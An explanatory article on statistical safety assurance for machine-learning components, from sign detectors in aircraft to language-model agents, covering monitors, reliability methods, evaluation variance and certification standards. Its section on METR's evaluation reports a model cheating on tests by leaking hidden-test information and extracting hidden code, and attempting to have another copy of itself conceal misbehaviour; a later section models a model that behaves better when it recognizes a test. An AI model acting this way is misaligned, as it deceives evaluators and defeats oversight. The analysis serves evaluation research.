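A fault tree normally gives the learned component one fixed failure probability, although the component is much more likely to fail on some images than on others. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) lets the probability change as images arrive. Its example is a line of automated vehicles that follow a human driver and read speed-limit signs.

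When the network recognizes a sign, a monitor called SafeML compares the image's colours with those of the training images for that sign. If the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, the monitor flags the image as unfamiliar. A Bayesian network, which is a model of linked probabilities, combines this flag with the vehicle's speed, its distance from the vehicle in front and the quality of the sensor readings to calculate how likely each of six safety states is.

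When speed and distance were both acceptable in the simulation, a flag from the monitor raised the estimated probability of a critical failure of the learned component from about 4% to 54%. The vehicle then switched to a simpler form of cruise control. Without the monitor, the system could report a safe state even when it had misread the speed limit.

The 54% is useful for choosing a response but is not a measured error rate. It was the same for six combinations of predicted and actual signs, including one in which the prediction was correct. Arshadizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor sometimes fails to flag unreliable images, and they have not tested the system on real vehicles.

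To use such a flag in a fault tree, engineers need to measure how often the component fails with and without it. Take the sign detector that fails on nearly all of the 1% of signs that are hard. Suppose a monitor flags 80% of the hard signs and 1% of the others. Then

failure rate when flagged ≈ 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.0099) ≈ 0.45

failure rate when not flagged ≈ 0.002 / 0.982 ≈ 0.002

The average is still about 1 in 100, because a flag alone doesn't prevent a miss. If the system responds to each flag by telling the pilots that the alert is unavailable, unannounced misses fall from 0.01 to 0.002 per approach, which is still ten times Pai's budget.

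### When people are the backup

This kind of warning helps only if the pilots can see the sign themselves. Fog hides signs from both pilots and cameras, so multiplying the average probability that the pilots overlook a sign by the average probability that the alert fails does not give the probability that both happen. The figures below are invented.

| Weather | Share of approaches | Pilots overlook the sign | Alert fails | Contribution to joint failures |
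|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Fog | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| All approaches | 1.00 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.0005 |

Multiplying the two averages gives 0.000012, but the pilots and the alert fail together about 40 times as often. Engineers can avoid this mistake by multiplying the two probabilities for each kind of weather and then averaging the results. This still underestimates joint failures if something else, such as a badly faded sign, affects both the pilots and the alert.

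The alert may also lead pilots to look for signs less carefully if it has worked for years. Suppose this doubles the share of signs they overlook in fog, from 0.1 to 0.2. Since the alert fails on half of the signs in fog, the pilots and the alert together would miss 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 of them, the same share the pilots missed before they had an alert.

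## Applying the method to language models and agents

Testers of language models and agents still have to define a demand and a failure, sample demands from the operational profile and count the failures, but each step is harder than it is for a sign detector, which does one job. A general-purpose language model may draft an email, summarize a contract and repair a program for the same person. An agent (a language model that uses tools and acts in several steps) may work for hours before it delivers a result.

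The formula for the error rate also needs a small change. Unlike the sign detector, most language models choose their words partly at random, and can answer the same prompt correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Each prompt x therefore counts in proportion to how often the model fails on it:

error rate = sum over all x of Pr(x) × P(the model fails on x)

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) describes other difficulties. A demand could be one prompt and its answer, or a whole conversation about a disputed bill. If it is a whole conversation, testers must decide how to count a customer who gives up halfway. The operational profile has to cover topics, languages, documents and earlier turns of the conversation. The layout of a prompt can also affect accuracy. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B,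 an older model, differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning.

People also disagree about what counts as an error. A refusal to answer may be a failure for one user and the safest response for another. Developers often use a second language model to grade answers. Such graders can give higher scores to long answers, answers in a certain position or answers like their own, and grading more answers does not remove these biases.

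An online service may also change between the test and actual use. A change to its model, standing instructions, search tools or filters can invalidate the estimate, just as retraining does for the sign detector.

### HIP-LLM

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) adapts software reliability methods to this problem. Its method, HIP-LLM, defines reliability as the probability that a model completes the next n tasks without failure. The tasks are independent draws from the operational profile, and the model starts each one in a new session. If the model succeeds on a random task with probability p, its reliability over n tasks is p^n.

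HIP-LLM sorts tasks into domains, such as coding, and divides each domain into narrower task types. It calculates a domain's success rate by averaging the rates for its task types, weighted by their share of use. It then combines the domain rates in the same way to get an overall rate.

The method assumes that success rates within a domain are related, so results for one task type also affect the estimates for the others. If the model gets C of N tasks of one type right, the estimate for that type is

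(C + μ × ν) / (N + ν)

where μ is the success rate expected in the domain and ν is the number of test results that this expectation counts as. HIP-LLM infers both from the results in the whole domain, together with a prior. Because nobody can justify one exact prior, it repeats the calculation for many priors within a stated range and reports the lowest and highest results.

Suppose ν is 25 and one assessor expects a success rate of 0.2, while another expects 0.8. If the model gets 120 of 250 tasks right, their estimates become 0.45 and 0.51. If it gets 5 of 10 right, they become 0.29 and 0.71. The wider the gap between the estimates, the more they still depend on the assessors' initial expectations.

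The team tested four models on two public sets of programming problems and two of reading questions.

| Test set | Tasks | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Basic Python programs | 44.0% | 47.1% | 45.0% | 44.7% |
| DS-1000 | Data-science programs | 49.0% | 42.0% | 49.3% | 48.3% |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a passage | 89.0% | 90.9% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
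| RACE-H | Multiple-choice questions from school reading exams | 82.0% | 55.2% | 84.0% | 85.9% |

HIP-LLM had no records of actual use, so it set each share in proportion to the size of the test set, which gave reading 85% of the weight. It then varied the mix of the two reading tests. The weighted averages below follow directly from the published success rates, and HIP-LLM's ranges shift in the same direction.

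| Share of RACE-H questions | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.3% | 89.4% |
| 51.7% | 72.4% | 86.9% |
| 90% | 58.8% | 84.6% |

The two models fail at almost the same rate when few of the questions are from RACE-H, but GPT-4o fails more than two and a half times as often as the other model when many are. This is the same reweighting as for day and night images, and it matters more for language models because their users differ so much.

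The published results for HIP-LLM contain some contradictions. GPT-4o has by far the lowest success rate on RACE-H in the paper's table, but the paper's description of HIP-LLM's results ranks it second. The paper also reports an expected success rate of 80% to 87% on the next task for all four models, while the published rates and shares give about 68% for GPT-4o. In a simulation with a large sample, two of HIP-LLM's three ranges for the median lie entirely outside its 90% intervals, which is impossible if both are correct.

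Sharing information between task types can also hide a weakness. Suppose testers try ten tasks of a rare type and the model gets two right. If μ is 0.9 and ν is 25, the estimated success rate is (2 + 22.5) / 35 = 0.70, compared with an observed rate of 0.20. Success on one type can be a poor guide to success on another, even within the same domain. GPT-4o's results on the two reading tests differ by 36 points.

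Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say that HIP-LLM does not apply to agents or long conversations, where one task affects the next. They tested how sensitive it is to a model's memory of earlier questions by raising the BoolQ success rate from 0.915 to as much as 0.945. This shows the effect of a higher success rate, but not the effect of failures occurring in runs, which dependence could also cause.

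### Whether reliability belongs to the model or the user

Zhao uses GPT-4o's 90.9% and 55.2% to argue more broadly that assessors should state a model's reliability only for specified users, with their own mix of tasks and definition of failure.

A study by Adams of nine large IBM software products found that about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures per year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. A benchmark of difficult questions may likewise reveal many weaknesses without measuring how often users encounter them.

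Zhao's example of a suitable claim concerns a customer-support service. Its operator accepts a new version only if the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of serious failures is below 2.5% of conversations. In the example, the measured rate is 1.8% but the bound is 2.9%, so the operator does not accept the version. Twelve failures in 667 independent conversations would give these figures. At the same failure rate, the operator would need about 1,450 conversations to bring the bound below 2.5%.

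The proposal is difficult to apply to individual users because few have 1,450 graded conversations. Assessors will have to group users, and a group's average can hide the same differences that a benchmark score hides. Users also adapt to a model. If they stop giving it tasks it does badly, the failures that assessors are trying to predict will change the operational profile.

The reading example is also weaker support than it appears. Zhao is the corresponding author of the HIP-LLM paper, so the example is not independent evidence, and he acknowledges that its task mixes are illustrative. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same change of mix moves the success rate by only about five points, so a single score would be fairly accurate for most readers of such passages. The user's task mix therefore matters more when the model's performance varies more between tasks. Zhao has not validated his framework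 as a whole, and he leaves agents for later work.

### Variation between prompts and between runs

Because a language model's answers vary, testers can collect more results either by adding prompts or by running the same prompts again. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources of variation. Some prompts are harder than others, and the model's answers to one prompt differ from run to run. For N randomly chosen prompts with K runs each,

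variance of the measured success rate = B/N + W/(N × K)

Here B is the variance between the prompts' own success rates, and W is the average variance between runs of the same prompt. Running each prompt more times reduces only the second term. B/N stays the same because the testers still have no results for prompts they did not try.

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports data from a small coding agent that attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It never solved 83 of them, always solved ten, and sometimes solved the other 35. Its overall success rate was 19.5%, and variation between runs of the same task made up 34% of the total variance. The table shows the standard error calculated from these figures, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, for an estimate that applies to new tasks of the same kind.

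| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1 | 128 | 3.5 |
| 128 | 4 | 512 | 3.0 |
| 128 | 8 | 1,024 | 2.9 |
| 128 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.8 |
| 512 | 1 | 512 | 1.75 |

Running 512 tasks once each gives a much smaller standard error than running 128 tasks any number of times. The calculation treats the tasks as independent, so the true standard errors are larger if several tasks come from the same software project and share its difficulties.

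Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, reach the same conclusion for a fixed budget. If the variance between tasks is five times the variance between runs, 100 tasks with four runs each give a 68% lower standard error than ten tasks with 40 runs each. They also ran a version of GPT-5 with web search 64 times on each of 26 difficult questions from GAIA, a test of AI assistants, and it succeeded 44.2% of the time. Another formula in their paper, which counts every rerun as a new independent task, gives a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points for this result. But they estimate that differences between questions account for 63% of the variance, which implies a standard error of nearly 8 points for new questions.

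Repeated runs are still useful when testers compare two models on the same prompts, because much of the variation between prompts cancels out. Wang found that most of the remaining variation is usually between runs, and averaging over several runs makes small differences between the models visible. But a safety claim concerns the failure rate itself, and testers need more prompts to estimate that.

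Repeated runs also show whether retrying would help. In a separate HIP-LLM experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 47.1% of 257 programming tasks on the first attempt and only 49.4% in at least one of three attempts. If every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success, three attempts would have solved 85%. Most failures therefore came from tasks the model could not do, and a system that retried would fail almost as often as one that did not.

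### How errors compound over many steps

An agent may need many correct steps to complete one task. If each step succeeds with probability s, errors are independent and the agent repairs none of them, then

P(the whole task succeeds) = s^(number of steps)

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

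An agent that is 99% reliable at each step completes only about 37% of 100-step tasks. To complete 99% of them, it can fail on only about one step in 10,000.

Both assumptions can be wrong. A programming agent can run its code, see an error message and correct the mistake. If it repairs 90% of its errors before they do harm, its effective success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, and it completes about 90% of the 100-step tasks.

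Errors may also cluster on certain tasks. Suppose the agent makes no errors on 90% of tasks and gets one step in ten wrong on the rest. The average success rate is still 99% per step, but the agent now completes about 90% of tasks instead of 37%. Clustering made failures more common for the sign detector because the component fails only after seven misses. An agent that cannot repair its errors fails a task after just one, so further errors on the same task do not add to the number of failed tasks.

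HIP-LLM also produces a curve that falls steeply as the number of tasks grows, but the fall follows from the assumption that separate tasks succeed independently. The study included no long sequences of dependent steps, so the curve is not evidence about agents.

The repeated runs of the small coding agent provide an indirect check. If all 128 tasks had the same number of steps and every step had the same chance of success, each run would succeed with a probability of 19.5%. Over eight runs, the agent would then fail about 23 tasks every time and would almost certainly have no task that it solved every time. It actually failed 83 tasks every time and solved ten every time, so the two assumptions cannot both hold for this agent. Differences in length could explain part of the gap, so the data do not rule out compounding within a task. A direct test would need tasks of similar difficulty but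 different lengths, with a record of which errors the agent repaired.

For a safety case, the curve is most useful as a warning against estimating an agent's success rate on a long task by multiplying its success rates on single steps. Repairs could make the true rate much higher, and steps that get harder as the task goes on could make it lower. Developers should test an agent that will do 100-step tasks on complete 100-step tasks.

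### When the scoring rule determines the result

Complete tasks still need a definition of success. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI models, published an attempt to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running. The test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

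METR detected cheating more often with this model than with any other public model it had tested using the same software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In some cases, the model's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about hidden tests. In another case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

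| How METR scores cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None reported |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is also far beyond the range in which it trusts its tasks.

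The way testers score cheating can greatly change the measured success rate. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four cases of cheating. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the testers discard those attempts and 70% if cheating counts as success. Discarding them removes the tasks on which the model tends to cheat, so it isn't a neutral choice. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it left METR with no data for several long tasks that would have been especially informative.

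Counting cheating as failure is the most sensible rule for a safety case, because hidden test answers do not exist in ordinary work. But under this rule, an agent that gives up and an agent that breaks into a protected file have both failed, though the second may do far more harm. Zhao notes that assessors of agents must examine intermediate actions and side effects even when the final answer is right. Developers can do this by keeping separate rates for unfinished tasks and forbidden actions, as they do for missed signs and false alerts.

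Some completed runs are not genuine attempts. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) gives the example of an agent that runs the wrong specialist model and still submits a result. The paper therefore separates whether an agent made a genuine attempt from how well it performed. Both matter to a user, but the two kinds of failure need different fixes.

Even the lowest of METR's estimates provides little information about high reliability. If failures occurred at a constant rate per hour of human work, a 50% success rate on 11.3-hour tasks would correspond to a 99% success rate only on tasks of about ten minutes. METR also believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the result depends on the test's prompts as well as its scoring.

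### When the model recognizes a test

The calculations so far assume that a model responds to a test prompt as it would to the same prompt in actual use. But a language model may behave differently when a prompt contains signs of a test, such as an artificial file name or an unusually tidy problem. The average error rate measured in testing may then differ from the rate in actual use.

Let a be the error rate when the model believes it is in a test and b the error rate when it does not. If it recognizes a share t of real tests and mistakes a share u of actual use for a test, then

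error rate in use − error rate in test = (t − u) × (b − a)

Suppose the model has an error rate of 0.001 on inputs it classifies as tests and 0.02 on all others. It correctly classifies 80% of test inputs and never misclassifies actual use as a test. The measured error rate is then 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.0048, while the rate in use is 0.02, about four times as high. A larger test would only measure the 0.0048 more precisely. Reweighting the test inputs by topic or language would not help either, because the difference between test and use exists within every category.

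The total variation distance leads to the same conclusion. If a model can recognize 80% of tests without mistaking any real input for a test, the distance between the distributions of test inputs and real inputs is at least 0.8. The general bound then allows the error rates in testing and in real use to differ by 80 percentage points or more, so the bound is useless for a safety claim.

METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, which also reasoned about the evaluation environment. These observations support the concern that a model's error rate may change when it recognizes a test, but METR did not report how often the model recognized one or how its error rate changed when it did. Incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

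METR could become more worried if later models misbehave much less in tests, because the models may have learned to avoid detection. A low error rate would then be ambiguous evidence. METR thinks a traditional evaluation before release cannot resolve this ambiguity and that outside testers would need deep access to a developer's internal systems.

Developers can make tests harder for a model to recognize by using requests recorded in actual service. This works best when each demand calls for a single answer. An agent's actions change what happens next, so a recording soon stops matching what the agent does. Testers then have to simulate the files, websites and people the agent deals with, and any flaw in the simulation may allow the agent to recognize the test.

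## Deciding whether the evidence is good enough

Testing and fault-tree analysis produce a number, such as an upper confidence bound of 1.8 missed signs in 10,000 approaches. Whoever then decides whether to put the system into service needs an acceptance criterion, which sets how much risk is tolerable, and a validation target, which sets the test result that would support a claim that the system meets the criterion.

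The terms "acceptance criterion" and "validation target" come from the car industry's standard ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when a system works as built but performs too poorly for the situation, such as when a camera network misses a pedestrian in fog. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) explains that the standard requires a numerical acceptance criterion and related validation targets for each safety goal.

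For the sign detector, the acceptance criterion could be Pai's budget of 2 missed signs in 10,000 approaches. The validation target could be 15,000 independent approaches without a miss, or about 23,700 with at most one. Either result would show with 95% confidence that the detector meets the criterion, and engineers can choose between them before the test. If the detector fails the test, they can improve it or plan a new test, but loosening the criterion would expose the public to more risk.

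A system can meet the validation target but not the criterion, for instance if all 15,000 approaches took place in summer. It can also miss the target despite meeting the criterion, because many good components fail a zero-error test.

### What the claim leaves out

Burton writes the criterion as a minimum probability of success among the inputs that satisfy stated assumptions. Let A(x) mean that input x satisfies the assumptions and G(x) that the system's output for x is acceptable. Then

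[sum of Pr(x) over all x with A(x) and G(x)] / [sum of Pr(x) over all x with A(x)] ≥ AC

where AC is the acceptance criterion. If x stands for a whole approach, Pai's budget corresponds to an AC of 0.9998.

Inputs outside the assumptions don't count in this formula, so developers can improve the result by narrowing the assumptions. In the earlier invented example, the network missed 60% of signs in fog and had an average miss rate of 0.0195. Excluding fog lowers the average to 0.0136, even though the network hasn't changed and aircraft still taxi in fog. A reviewer should accept the lower figure only if something reliably switches the alert off in fog and tells the pilots that it is off.

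The operating limits also need checking. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, used an algorithm to learn the limits of an automated parking system from simulated runs. In heavy rain, at speeds above about 57 kilometres per hour and in certain light, the published rules permit operation when visibility is below about 2.6 kilometres and forbid it when visibility is better. An engineer would expect the reverse, and the result may only reflect which runs the simulation happened to include.

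### Three ways to set the criterion

In their work on reliability assessment, Dong and colleagues list several principles that regulators use to decide how much risk is acceptable. They take "globally at least equivalent" from French railway law, which requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. US rules for medical devices contain a similar test of "substantial equivalence". British law requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", taking into account the cost and effort of reducing it further. Aviation mostly uses fixed numerical limits instead.

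These principles can lead to different decisions about the same component. Suppose a new sign detector's upper confidence bound is 1.5 missed signs in 10,000 approaches. An existing alert that uses an airport map misses 1 in 10,000, and a cheap software update would halve the new detector's misses.

| Criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| Fixed limit of 2 in 10,000 | The detector passes |
| At least as safe as the existing alert | The developers have not shown this |
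| As low as reasonably practicable | The developers should install the update first |

A fixed limit is the easiest to apply because engineers can divide it into error budgets before they build anything. However, somebody has to justify the number, and developers who have met it have no reason to keep improving.

Comparing a system with an existing one avoids the need to choose a numerical target. Dong and colleagues expect average human performance to become the benchmark for many learned systems, and they cite studies of self-driving cars whose targets range from as safe as human drivers to 100 times safer. Showing that a fleet is no worse than American drivers takes about 275 million miles without a death, while showing a death rate 100 times lower takes 27.5 billion.

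Equivalence is also hard to demonstrate statistically. If a new system is exactly as safe as the old one, a test at 95% confidence has only about a 5% chance of showing that it is no worse. Developers therefore have to build a clearly safer system, or the regulator has to accept a margin, such as a failure rate up to 20% higher than the old system's.

The principle of reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable requires an estimate of what each improvement would achieve. A fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year makes about 150,000 approaches to signs. At a miss rate of 1.5 in 10,000, halving the component's misses would prevent about 11 missing alerts per year. If the pilots independently overlook one sign in 1,000, the improvement would prevent about one case every 90 years in which the component and the pilots miss the same sign. That probably justifies a cheap software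 update, but it may not justify a second camera on every aircraft. The principle alone could permit a very high risk because reducing it would be expensive, so it works best below a fixed limit that no system may exceed.

### Burton's causal model

Whichever criterion applies, engineers need a reason to believe that the measured rate will hold in service. Burton bases his argument on how failures come about, adapting an older model of dependability in which faults cause errors and some errors lead to failures.

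| Stage | Example for the sign detector |
|---|---|
| Cause | The training images contain almost no snow |
| Insufficiency in the model | The network recognizes a sign only if its whole white bar is visible |
| Triggering condition | Snow covers half of a sign |
| Error | The network misses the sign in ten of 12 images |
| Failure | The software does not confirm the sign, and the crew gets no alert |

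Engineers can intervene at several points, for example by adding snowy training images or by checking the network's output against an airport map.

Burton objects to directly measured failure rates on the grounds that a learned component's failures are concentrated in certain triggering conditions. If every input were equally likely to cause a failure, a large enough sample would give a good estimate. Instead, the measured rate depends on how often the test includes the triggering conditions, and nobody can fully describe the distribution of inputs for a system as complex as a self-driving car.

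This objection needs some qualification, because uneven failures do not bias the average if testers sample at random from actual use. Suppose one network fails on 1 in 10,000 images of every kind, while another fails only on snow-covered signs, which make up 1 in 10,000 images. A random test of 30,000 images has the same 95% chance of exposing a failure in either network. The networks differ when the test doesn't match actual use. If testers collect the images in summer, they will see about three failures from the first network and none from the second. If snow-covered signs then become ten times as common, the second network's failure rate rises tenfold while the first one's stays the same. Direct measurement is therefore weak evidence mainly when the operational profile is uncertain or likely to change, which is the usual situation.

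Burton adds three other categories of evidence, one of which concerns the model's weaknesses. Testers examine whether errors are scattered or consecutive, search for triggering conditions, and measure how much they can disturb an input before the answer changes. They may also use heat maps to see which parts of an image influenced the answer, although Burton notes that such methods do not necessarily measure anything that leads to failures.

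Another category covers protection during operation, such as comparing the camera's detections with radar or slowing the vehicle in bad weather. Burton measures this protection by its diagnostic coverage, the share of potentially hazardous errors it catches. The last category covers design changes, such as better training data, a different type of model or narrower operating conditions. The engineers collect the other evidence again after each change.

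The following invented figures show how coverage and error rates combine. A missed sign counts as caught if the system warns the pilots in time that the alert is unavailable.

| Cause of missed signs | Misses per 10,000 approaches | Share caught | Remaining misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 3.0 | 80% | 0.6 |
| Low sun | 2.0 | 50% | 1.0 |
| Other known causes | 0.2 | 0% | 0.2 |
| Total | 5.2 | | 1.8 |

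The total is within the budget of 2. If the protection caught only 35% of the misses caused by low sun, the total would be 2.1, which is over budget. The table also omits causes that nobody has found.

Burton describes the step from such evidence to the actual failure rate as a "leap of faith" that engineers should make as small as possible, but he does not explain how to measure its size. For his example, a pedestrian detector, he lists causes, countermeasures and ways to measure them, but not the values the detector would have to reach. His model is therefore more useful for finding gaps in a safety case than for deciding when the case is complete. He concludes that assurance for machine learning will need statistical arguments about the remaining failure rate, supported by an understanding of what causes the failures.

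### When an acceptable average should still be refused

An average error rate can hide that errors occur where they do the most harm. Suppose 95% of "No Entry" signs are at closed taxiways, where entering by mistake causes a delay, and 5% are at active runways, where it could cause a collision.

| Detector | Misses per 10,000 signs at taxiways | Misses per 10,000 signs at runways | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
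| A | 1 | 20 | 1.95 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2.00 |

Detector A has the better average but misses ten times as many runway signs. The National Academies recommend much lower error rates in scenarios that lead to worse harm. Developers can work toward these rates by giving more harmful errors more weight during training.

Existing safety practice has a solution to this problem. Aviation sets a different limit for each level of severity, and ISO 21448 requires a criterion for each safety goal. Engineers who make runway signs a separate safety goal with its own limit would reject detector A.

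Errors that fall on one group of people are harder to deal with, because the harm to each person is equally severe. Suppose wheelchair users make up 1% of the pedestrians a car encounters, and its detector misses 20 in 1,000 of them but only 1 in 1,000 other pedestrians. The average is 1.19 in 1,000, well within a limit of 2 in 1,000. Removing the extra risk to wheelchair users would lower the average by only 16%, so developers who look only at the average have little reason to do it.

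The usual reply is that regulators accept every system on some average. Human drivers also miss some groups more than others, and a rule against uneven errors would exclude every system, including those that would save lives. Regulators cannot demand a low error rate in every conceivable group, because a fixed network is either right or wrong on a given image, so one can always define a group narrowly enough that the network fails on all of it.

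Some averaging is unavoidable, as this reply says, but that doesn't make one average enough. Before testing, regulators can name the groups that matter and set a maximum error rate for each, in addition to the limit on the average. Good candidates are groups whose members face the risk repeatedly, cannot avoid it or would be worse off than under the existing system. Burton allows for such requirements when he mentions equal distribution of errors across classes of input as a possible constraint.

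Dong and colleagues also list "minimum endogenous mortality", the principle that a new system should not significantly increase the risk to the population with the lowest natural death rate. This benchmark is strict because that population has little background risk, but meeting it does not show whether other groups bear more of the new risk.

Error-rate limits for specific groups also require more testing. Showing that the detector misses fewer than 2 in 1,000 wheelchair users takes about 1,500 encounters without a miss. If wheelchair users make up 1% of pedestrians, a random sample would need about 150,000 people to include that many, so the testers would need to seek out wheelchair users.

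### Doubt about the argument itself

A calculated failure rate is valid only if the argument behind it is sound. The fault tree may omit a cause, or two detectors that the engineers treated as independent may share a weakness. If d is the probability that the argument is flawed, the overall probability of failure is

(1 − d) × rate if the argument is sound + d × rate if it is flawed

Suppose engineers calculate a failure rate of 1 in a billion per hour, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument is flawed, in which case the system fails once in 1,000 hours. The overall rate is then about 0.000000001 + 0.001 × 0.001, or roughly 1 in a million per hour, which is 1,000 times the calculated rate.

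| Calculated rate | Chance that the argument is flawed | Rate if it is flawed | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | about 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | about 2 in 10,000 |

Making the calculated rate 1,000 times lower has almost no effect, because nearly all the risk comes from the possibility of a flaw. To support a claim near 1 in a billion, the engineers would need to be wrong about only one argument in a million. That is hard to believe, because published analyses contain mistakes. Pai, for example, found that the earlier study of the braking system had misclassified a failure in its fault tree. Pai's target is much less demanding, and the last row shows that a claim of that size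 can still be supported with a 1% chance of a flaw.

A long argument is more likely than a short one to contain a flaw. If it depends on ten assumptions that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 1 in 100. A second, separate argument for the same claim helps only if it doesn't share the first one's assumptions. For example, two analyses that use the same operational profile will both be wrong if the profile is wrong.

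Experience in service can reduce the doubt. If a flaw in the argument meant one failure per 1,000 hours, the system would have only a 1 in 22,000 chance of running 10,000 hours without failing, so a clean record of that length would almost rule out such a flaw. It would be much weaker evidence against a flaw that causes one failure per 10,000 hours, because the chance of a clean record would then be 37%. The overall failure rate would still be about 38 in a billion. Reducing the extra risk to 1 in a billion, whatever constant failure rate a flaw might cause, takes about 370,000 hours without a failure. Even then, the result depends on the engineers' initial 99.9% confidence in their argument.

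This is a good reason to introduce a system gradually, with an independent backup, so that major mistakes in the argument are found before people depend on the system.

### Rules and standards in late 2026

Aviation regulators have not finished their rules for learned components. EASA published its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It sets general requirements for trustworthy AI, in response to the European Union's AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the requirements to individual fields of aviation. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. In September, EASA had not yet responded to them or published the second proposal.

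In June 2026, EASA also released a new version of its concept paper for a ten-week consultation. The new version adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and systems that operate with little or no human intervention.

In a summary for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) says the amount of evidence should match both the safety risk and how far people rely on the system. For example, software tools may not need formal qualification if somebody checks their output fully and independently. EASA expects evidence that the training and test data are representative, that the model works throughout its declared operating conditions, and that the results link clearly to the safety assessment. It also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough unless that person has a workable role, suitable training and a way to override the system.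 The summary gives no maximum error rate, so the numerical limit has to come from the safety assessment.

The joint SAE and EUROCAE committee that was debating failure rates in 2023 is writing a standard called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited public comments on a draft from August to mid-September of that year. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but in October 2026 the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. Supporting information and worked use cases should follow by June 2027. A manufacturer that applies for approval now therefore has to agree with the regulator on what evidence to provide.

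For cars, ISO 21448 provides the distinction between criteria and targets, but Burton describes it as a standard for performance limits in general. In 2022 he named ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/IEC TR 5469 as first-generation standards for machine learning, both still in preparation. ISO published ISO/IEC TR 5469 in 2024. Reviewers of an automated car should check which edition of ISO/PAS 8800 applies and should also check the United Nations vehicle regulations on automated driving.

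In the United States, the National Academies' 2025 report offers findings and a research agenda instead of rules. It recommends that developers test in each scenario, have a separate team collect the data for verification, and check for misleading shortcuts, as when a classifier told bears from dogs by the snow in the background. It also finds that the evidence that a system recognizes unfamiliar inputs depends on assumptions that nobody can check until the system is in use, which limits what any approval before deployment can mean. The report also says that general performance measures are usually not sufficient for evaluating safety, and that there is little published guidance on evaluating learned components after deployment. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a US research report from June 2026, also describes uncertainty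 about how to certify these technologies with confidence.

### What retraining does to earlier evidence

The National Academies argue that a system in a changing environment must keep learning, because it will encounter objects that its developers did not foresee. But each round of retraining produces a different network, and the Academies warn that small changes to data or model settings can have very large effects on behaviour. The developers therefore have to work out which parts of the safety case still apply after each round.

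| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Failure rates of the camera and computer | Still valid if the hardware and its workload are unchanged |
| Signs per flight and shares of weather | Still valid if the aircraft's use is unchanged |
| Missed signs per approach | Test again |
| How misses cluster | Test again, because different signs may now be hard |
| Share of misses that a monitor catches | Test again, because the network now misses different images |
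| Joint failures with a second detector | Test again |

The old test results still provide some information about the new network. Whenever the new network is wrong, either the old one was wrong too or the two give different answers. Therefore

new error rate ≤ old error rate + share of inputs on which the networks disagree

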